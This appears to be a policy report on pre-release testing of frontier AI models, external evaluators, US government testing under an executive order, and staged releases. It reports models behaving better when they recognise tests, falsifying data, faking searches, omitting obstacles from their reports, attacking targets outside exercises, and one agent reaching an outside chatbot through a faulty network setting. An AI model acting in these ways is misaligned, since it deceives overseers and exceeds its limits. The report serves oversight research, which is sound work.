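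A test understates a model's failure rate if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share *r* of real cases, recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, and always behaves well in those runs. The test will then show a failure rate of (1 − *a*)*r*. If the model recognises half the runs, the measured rate is half the true one, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one. If it recognises every run, the measured rate is zero, and the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

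Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and the rate of awareness was high.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result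 is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real environment. The institute did not dismiss the result on those grounds, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them.

In its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra came close to that description three months later. It misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests, showed more awareness, and included less incriminating material in its reasoning. Either better behaviour or better hiding could produce those results. METR thinks conventional pre-deployment tests cannot distinguish between them, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

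### Replaying real conversations

If models recognise tests by their artificial form, developers can build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the unreleased model write the next reply, and an AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

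GPT-5.2 showed about as much awareness in these replays as in real use, with all three measures within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

They compared the replays with the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses in its system cards. In 13 cases where the two methods could be compared, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. For example, the difficult prompts did not reveal an increase in unsafe answers about extremist content. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 gave any in response to those prompts, but after release the rate rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, which is still very low.

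The forecasts of actual rates were rougher. They were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and the two were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it has run a search. The rate predicted from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

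The researchers traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the replay system and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system. They have since fixed one likely cause, so later forecasts may be better.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one took much less work than the replays and was about as accurate. The replays gave a better forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They did best where behaviour had changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. Developers most need a forecast for these large changes, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

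The researchers disclosed that they filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterwards, before looking at the real results. After seeing the results, they corrected errors in the figures for the comparison methods. In the final analysis the replays outperformed the difficult prompts with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because of those late corrections. With the original forecasts the p-value was 0.13, which is not statistically significant. It would take several more releases, with nothing changed after the forecast, to show how reliable the method is.

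The same AI grader produced both the forecast and the real count, so the two numbers could agree and both be too low if the grader regularly misses some misbehaviour.

Old conversations also leave things out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes this point about replaying past work through a new system for scheduling it.

According to the 2026 paper, an old system's records can be artificially easy because they omit requests that users never made because the system was slow, and difficult work that went to another part of the system. The same applies to chatbots, since people use a more capable model for things nobody tried with its predecessor. OpenAI's study also left out business customers, file attachments and traffic from other companies' software.

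Outsiders can try the method without a company's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying work that involves tools is harder, because an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. When OpenAI simulated internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, it used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, and Astra still had about 57%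 fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it misses tasks in which a model recognised the simulation and wrote nothing about it.

### Failures too rare to sample

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The rule of three sets a similar limit on any test that only counts failures. For the rarest and worst outcomes, developers need a way to extrapolate.

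The same request can produce different answers on different attempts. A request that draws a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always look safe if a tester tries it once. For this reason, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad answer for each request in a sample, then study how the highest of those probabilities grows as the sample gets larger.

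In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the trend continued, the riskiest of 10 million requests would have a chance of one in 100. A developer could then look for the problem before the model had received nearly that many requests.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of bad behaviour grew predictably with the number of requests. Their forecasts could anticipate behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested. These forecasts depend on the trend continuing and on later requests resembling the sample. But a determined attacker deliberately chooses unusual requests, and a new tool can create a kind of failure that no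 earlier request could have triggered.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that selection. This would make better use of a limited number of trials, but testers would still need some idea of which conversations those are.

### How strong the safeguards are

Attackers can try repeatedly, so the success rate for single attempts can understate the risk. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks selected from its public contests. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of the same kind of attack, 0.21% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts at that rate were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3%.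 Both results can be right because the attacks differed, but a customer who saw only the internal figure would have expected better protection than Gray Swan measured.

Another measure is the time skilled people need to defeat a safeguard. Participants in Claude Fable 5's bug bounty spent 1,000 hours without success. If everyone was equally skilled and the chance of success was the same every hour, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one success in about every 330 hours. Fifty people working eight hours each would exceed that in a day. The assumption of equal skill is doubtful, given how quickly the UK's AI Security Institute made progress. Hours are a more useful measure when the same team attacks successive versions with the same tools and goal, and the developer reports the time to each success.

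Newer versions can be less resistant to jailbreaks than older ones. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found this in some respects with its GPT-6.2 models, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. He describes the problem as partly mitigated. A developer that had relied on Astra's good results from September would have missed this weakness.

### What a pass is worth

Testing is most clearly worthwhile when it finds a fault that the developer then fixes, as happened with the weak refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. An audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For this purpose, a test has to produce a real example that someone acts on, but it doesn't have to predict how often the fault will occur. Even then, developers should check that the fault lies in the model because, as with Gringras's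 missing answer options, a test can create part of the failure it measures.

A pass is much weaker evidence, as Astra shows. OpenAI gave it very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding system that it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked such targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's simulation, which presented a similar temptation, Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that the fault was gone. OpenAI cautions that its result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

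A pass predicts less about behaviour after release if the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed, because the changes may have fixed only the examples in the test. Fresh tests that the developer did not use in training reduce this risk. A misleading pass does harm when people act on it, for example by widening access or relaxing a safeguard they would otherwise have kept. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that its pre-release checks had failed to stop.

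Testing can be well worth doing even when passing proves little. There is fairly good evidence that tests find faults, and that replays can show whether common misbehaviour will become more or less frequent. The evidence is poor for rare, severe failures and for models that recognise tests, which are the cases where a mistaken release would do the most harm.

Better records would let readers judge how much confidence to place in a passed test. Developers could publish forecasts of a model's behaviour before each release, then report the actual rates a few weeks later using the same grader. They could also list every serious fault found in a model, with the date and the method that found it. Readers can learn little about testing from a list of faults fixed before release unless they can compare it with the faults found afterwards.

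One reason it is hard to judge how well tests predict behaviour is that developers seldom release models that fail badly, which leaves little to compare with the models that pass. The best opportunities to check come when a developer releases a model despite a worse result. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found in testing that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If the test predicts behaviour after release, the same increase should appear in customers' sessions, which OpenAI could check.

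## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Developers run most pre-release tests on their own models, decide what counts as a pass and choose which results to publish. External testers, either government bodies or independent organisations, provide a check on those choices. But they can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so the terms of access affect how useful their findings are.

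### From agreement to report

Before an external test begins, the testers and the developer agree on what the testers may see. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risks from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, the work involved technical access to each company's models, a review of non-public information about their abilities and controls, and a private report for each company. METR published its overall findings in May.

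Developers often give evaluators access to a model through an API. For its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning. It tried the model on a few tasks, including one that called for open-ended research and a written report. However, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could question how Anthropic interpreted those scores, but it could not have rechecked many of them in that time.

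Outsiders sometimes examine a developer's written argument and do little or no testing of their own. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing material from the public version, which readers could not judge themselves.

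In return, testers promise to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The testers then write a report, and the developer normally sees a draft. Unless a law or a contract requires more, the developer can choose to fix any faults the testers found, print their summary in its system card, or release the model unchanged.

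### Executive Order 14409

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the government since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, and that the centre had renegotiated the two older ones. No statute sets out the centre's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a later administration could drop them.

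President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, which allows the government up to 30 days with a model. According to Tom's Hardware, he had abandoned a draft in May that would have given it 90 days.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

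A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, the vetted organisations that get a model before the public. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider-risk protections.

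The agencies get at most 30 days with a model before its first outside release, which may come well before the public launch. A developer could give them only three days and still meet the terms, though that is not long to test a model for difficult attacks. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, unusual helpfulness with biological weapons would not make a model a covered model.

Taking part in government testing is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic later said it would submit its frontier models for testing before release. Companies deciding whether to volunteer now know that the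 government has other ways to stop a launch.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. A White House official told Stanciuc that they met the deadline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

The White House seems to have changed its approach to testing open-weight models within days. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that a White House meeting with AI executives on 4 August included discussion of leaving these models out of testing. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level ability. There is a good case for including them, since developers cannot recall them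 after release.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu makes two criticisms of the order. First, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Second, the government has not published any criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether it chooses them fairly. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

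The research centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers. They could probably catch technical errors without adding much delay. They would be less help against political pressure, since the government funds them.

### The independence of the US centre

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

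The centre also moved closer to the president's staff. On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber chiefs. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

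The Associated Press portrays the centre as weak. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the centre's parent institute to fill in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Some critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Neither account includes an example of an altered finding, so the worry is about what could happen under the new arrangement. But outsiders would have little chance of spotting one while the centre publishes nothing.

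### An argument over a factor of two

Independent evaluators have published much more about their disagreements with developers. The best-documented disagreement is between METR and Anthropic, over the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Twice in 2026, METR disputed what Anthropic had written about AI doing AI research. If AI greatly speeds up that research, each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to test the one before.

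Anthropic's February report described the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would lead to a catastrophe by automating research as very low. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

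The second dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic told the public that the research was significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says Anthropic's central estimate there was just under a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

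In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

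Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

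The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

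An interval that wide cannot show whether the true factor was slightly above or slightly below two. Anthropic had to decide what to do while it was unsure, and an early-warning threshold is not much use if the company waits for certainty before acting on it. METR's complaint about the wording also seems fair, because Anthropic's public "not yet" was firmer than its private one, and the public would not have known that without METR.

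The public cannot check METR's conclusion very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of this evidence could plausibly mean more than one thing.

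### Who controls the published text

Anthropic's control over METR's reports varied a good deal, even within one autumn. In October, for instance, METR published a short report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have blocked.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
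|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Ten business days of API access, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything non-public, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

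The evaluations with the deepest access were also the most heavily redacted. This is not surprising, because a company has little to redact when evaluators see only information it would be willing to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms on 15 October. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and may redact only narrow categories of information fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. As written, these terms are stricter for Anthropic than those of the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement.

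Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is useful, but METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and lack a bank inspector's legal powers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that access matters, but so do the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

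Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. An evaluator probably cannot be fully independent operationally, since it has nothing to test until a developer provides a model.

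### Short tests and shared access

Most external testers work with far less than METR had in November. In late July, several of them described their conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said their time with a model before release had fallen sharply, in some cases from weeks to days. Several testers often have to share one API connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large test. Harder tests also use more computing power, which makes them more expensive.

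Caps on the number of runs limit what a test can establish. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 runs a day for three days. If one tester makes all 3,000 runs and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If four testers split the runs equally and find no failures, each has only 750 runs and can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.4%. They can pool their results only if they ran the same test.

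Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might get less access to the next model, or none, so it has a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks it to be. METR's two disputes with Anthropic are some evidence against this worry, since Anthropic widened METR's access after the first. But they show only how one company treated one well-known evaluator, and a less prominent evaluator may have less freedom.

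Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which had three days with GPT-6 Astra, objects to the timing of the tests. He argues that release to outsiders is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in, which took place during OpenAI's own testing, supports his argument. METR's spring pilot partly addressed this concern by examining agents already at work inside four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer consult the government about a model still under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to the model's release.

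### What outside tests have changed

The clearest benefit of outside testing so far is that it finds faults the developer can still fix. SecureBio told OpenAI about weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra more than two weeks before release, and the updated model refused every request in the same test. METR's criticism of the February risk report had a smaller effect, changing only the evidence and wording of a document.

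Other findings informed the public more than they changed the developer's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model released in September, attacked targets outside an exercise, which OpenAI's own tests of similar behaviour had not shown. In another test, described by Money Today, the institute gave an unreleased OpenAI model a simulated company network to attack in 32 stages. The attack would have taken an expert about 20 hours, and the model completed it in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%, but even a 3% rate would matter to a company under attack, because an attacker can run the model many times.

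None of these tests is known to have stopped a release. The models may have been safe enough, or the developers may have already decided to go ahead. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. Developers could help by recording their planned release decision before an external test and then publishing whether the result changed it.

### Who gets tested

Most external testing before release involves a few large companies. The US centre has agreements with five companies, and METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in pilot risk assessments. This focus makes sense if the most capable models carry the most severe risks, but it also means that companies with large testing teams of their own get most of the outside help.

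South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers more models, but later. By 6 August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models from South Korea and abroad, none of them before release, according to figures from the science ministry in Money Today. The country has no legal or institutional channel through which a company could hand over an unreleased model, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one. (The newspaper contrasts this with a US system that it describes as compulsory, which the American order rules out.)

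A test after release can still help a company such as Kakao, the South Korean internet group whose Kanana models the institute has evaluated. If the company runs a model on its own servers, it can tighten a filter or train the model further in response to the results. If it has released the model's weights openly, it can use the results only to improve the next version.

The institute published its results for Kanana. The ministry says that this is very rare for a government test of a commercial model, and that the UK has published only two such evaluations, both joint projects with the US. The ministry's count looks too low, because Money Today describes the UK institute's public report on the OpenAI model, and the American centre published reviews until June. Publication helps a small developer's customers, who may have no other independent information about the model, but it may also make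 the developer less willing to volunteer for a test before launch.

Small developers elsewhere have fewer options. The American framework is for the most advanced US models, and its threshold is classified, so a company near the threshold could find out whether its model is covered only by asking. The US centre's tasks include evaluating foreign models, so a foreign company's model may be tested whether or not the company asks. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but only after its release, and the developer does not control what they test or whether they share their findings with it.

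Neither of the independent evaluators METR and Apollo is known to run a regular testing programme for small developers. Commercial firms such as EquiStamp, which builds tests of AI systems, might take them on as paying clients. A small developer that pays for its own assessment should at least agree beforehand that the evaluator may publish a bad result.

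## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages assumes that its tests have missed something. How much protection the stages give depends mostly on how likely the developer is to notice a failure and how quickly it then acts.

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the larger versions and whether software could detect their text, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

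The delay achieved less than it might have, because two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full model in August. OpenAI also could not have reversed any stage of the release, since each one put a set of weights on the internet.

Frontier developers now mostly stage releases by changing who can use the model instead of its size, and keep the weights on their own servers. Six stages are common, though few models go through all of them.

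| Stage | Who has access | What the developer watches | What should stop the next step | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and the company's own systems | Use of tools, data leaving the company, attempts to get around restrictions | A failed review of the model's conduct, or a serious alert nobody can explain | Access, yes; damage or theft of the weights, no |
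| Trusted partners | Organisations the developer picks | Partners' findings and the security of their accounts | Safeguards too weak for people the developer has not vetted | Access, yes; what partners have learned, no |
| Limited preview | Applicants who pass a check | Misuse by each account, and refusals of legitimate work | Misuse that the checks failed to prevent | Yes, one account at a time |
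| Small share of users | Perhaps 1% of ordinary users | Failure rates compared with the current model, and complaints | A fault that is more frequent or more serious than in the current model | Yes, quickly, if the old model is still running |
| Everyone | Any customer | Patterns of abuse across accounts, jailbreaks, public complaints | Dangerous abilities after retraining, if the developer plans to publish the weights | Yes, but customers lose a service they rely on |
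| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Public reports only | There is no next step | No |

### Staff first

OpenAI moves a model from research to internal deployment only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document. The review matters because the model then leaves its sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of staff coding work to see how the model behaves. After deployment, it monitors everything the model does, looking especially for confidential data leaving the company.

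OpenAI has also published a rule for pausing work on its most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default when the teams are unsure. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

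On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert had top priority, that was five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not include the time people take to decide, which may have been most of the delay in September.

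Well before these events, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that harm can begin during internal use. It compared pre-deployment testing to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even if its developer never sells it. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms.

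OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule tied to public release would not have applied to it.

The best reply is to treat internal deployment as a release, with a review before it and a rule for stopping it. Anthropic did this with its 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and still considers testing before public release likely to be necessary. METR's objection is therefore a reason to start the stages earlier. Earlier reviews do not solve the problem of theft, however. METR points out that a developer can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

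Internal use also lacks some of the checks that customers provide. Staff may hesitate to criticise a colleague's project, and outsiders may not know the model exists. METR therefore wants companies to disclose how they decide to scale up and use their models internally, and to protect whistleblowers much better.

After a pause, the developer needs some basis for starting again. When OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model in 2026, it built a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention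 of them. Testing new safeguards on the situations that led to a pause is a sensible condition for ending it, although here OpenAI both chose the situations and graded the results.

### Partners chosen by the developer

Developers usually give the model next to organisations they select. (In the United States, the government may get voluntary early access up to 30 days before these organisations do.) Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with selected researchers before publishing them. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, which is true only of restricting a model over fears about hacking.

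The partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June the company announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. That would bring the total to around 200, while TechSpot reported a total of 150.

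Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The value of the partners' head start therefore depends on how much they can fix in that time. The number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of whether the restricted stage is working than the number found.

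Anthropic required safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities before general release. In the 2 June announcement, it wrote that it had not yet built them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered sufficient.

These statements can both be honest. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and the work may have been completed in the last week. But readers of the first announcement could not have guessed how soon the second would follow. A condition such as "when the safeguards are good enough" restrains a developer only as much as its own judgement does. If the developer published the test that the safeguards must pass, outsiders could see whether it had met its condition or relaxed it.

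A partner stage without incidents is also weak evidence about what will happen in a wider release. Partners want to keep their access and have little reason to attack the safeguards, so the developer learns how the model performs for honest users. It still needs red teaming to learn what happens when people try to misuse the model.

### Applicants who pass a check

In a limited preview, people apply for access and the developer checks them against set criteria. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

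The programme has tiers. Anyone who passes the first check gets existing models that refuse less often when a security question could serve either attack or defence. People who provide further proof that they are defenders can ask for a specialised model. In April that model was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people used the model, such as through another company's platform or under an agreement not to keep data.

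Later versions followed the same pattern. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. In August the company split its wider security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group within the Red tier, with the rest of that tier to follow.

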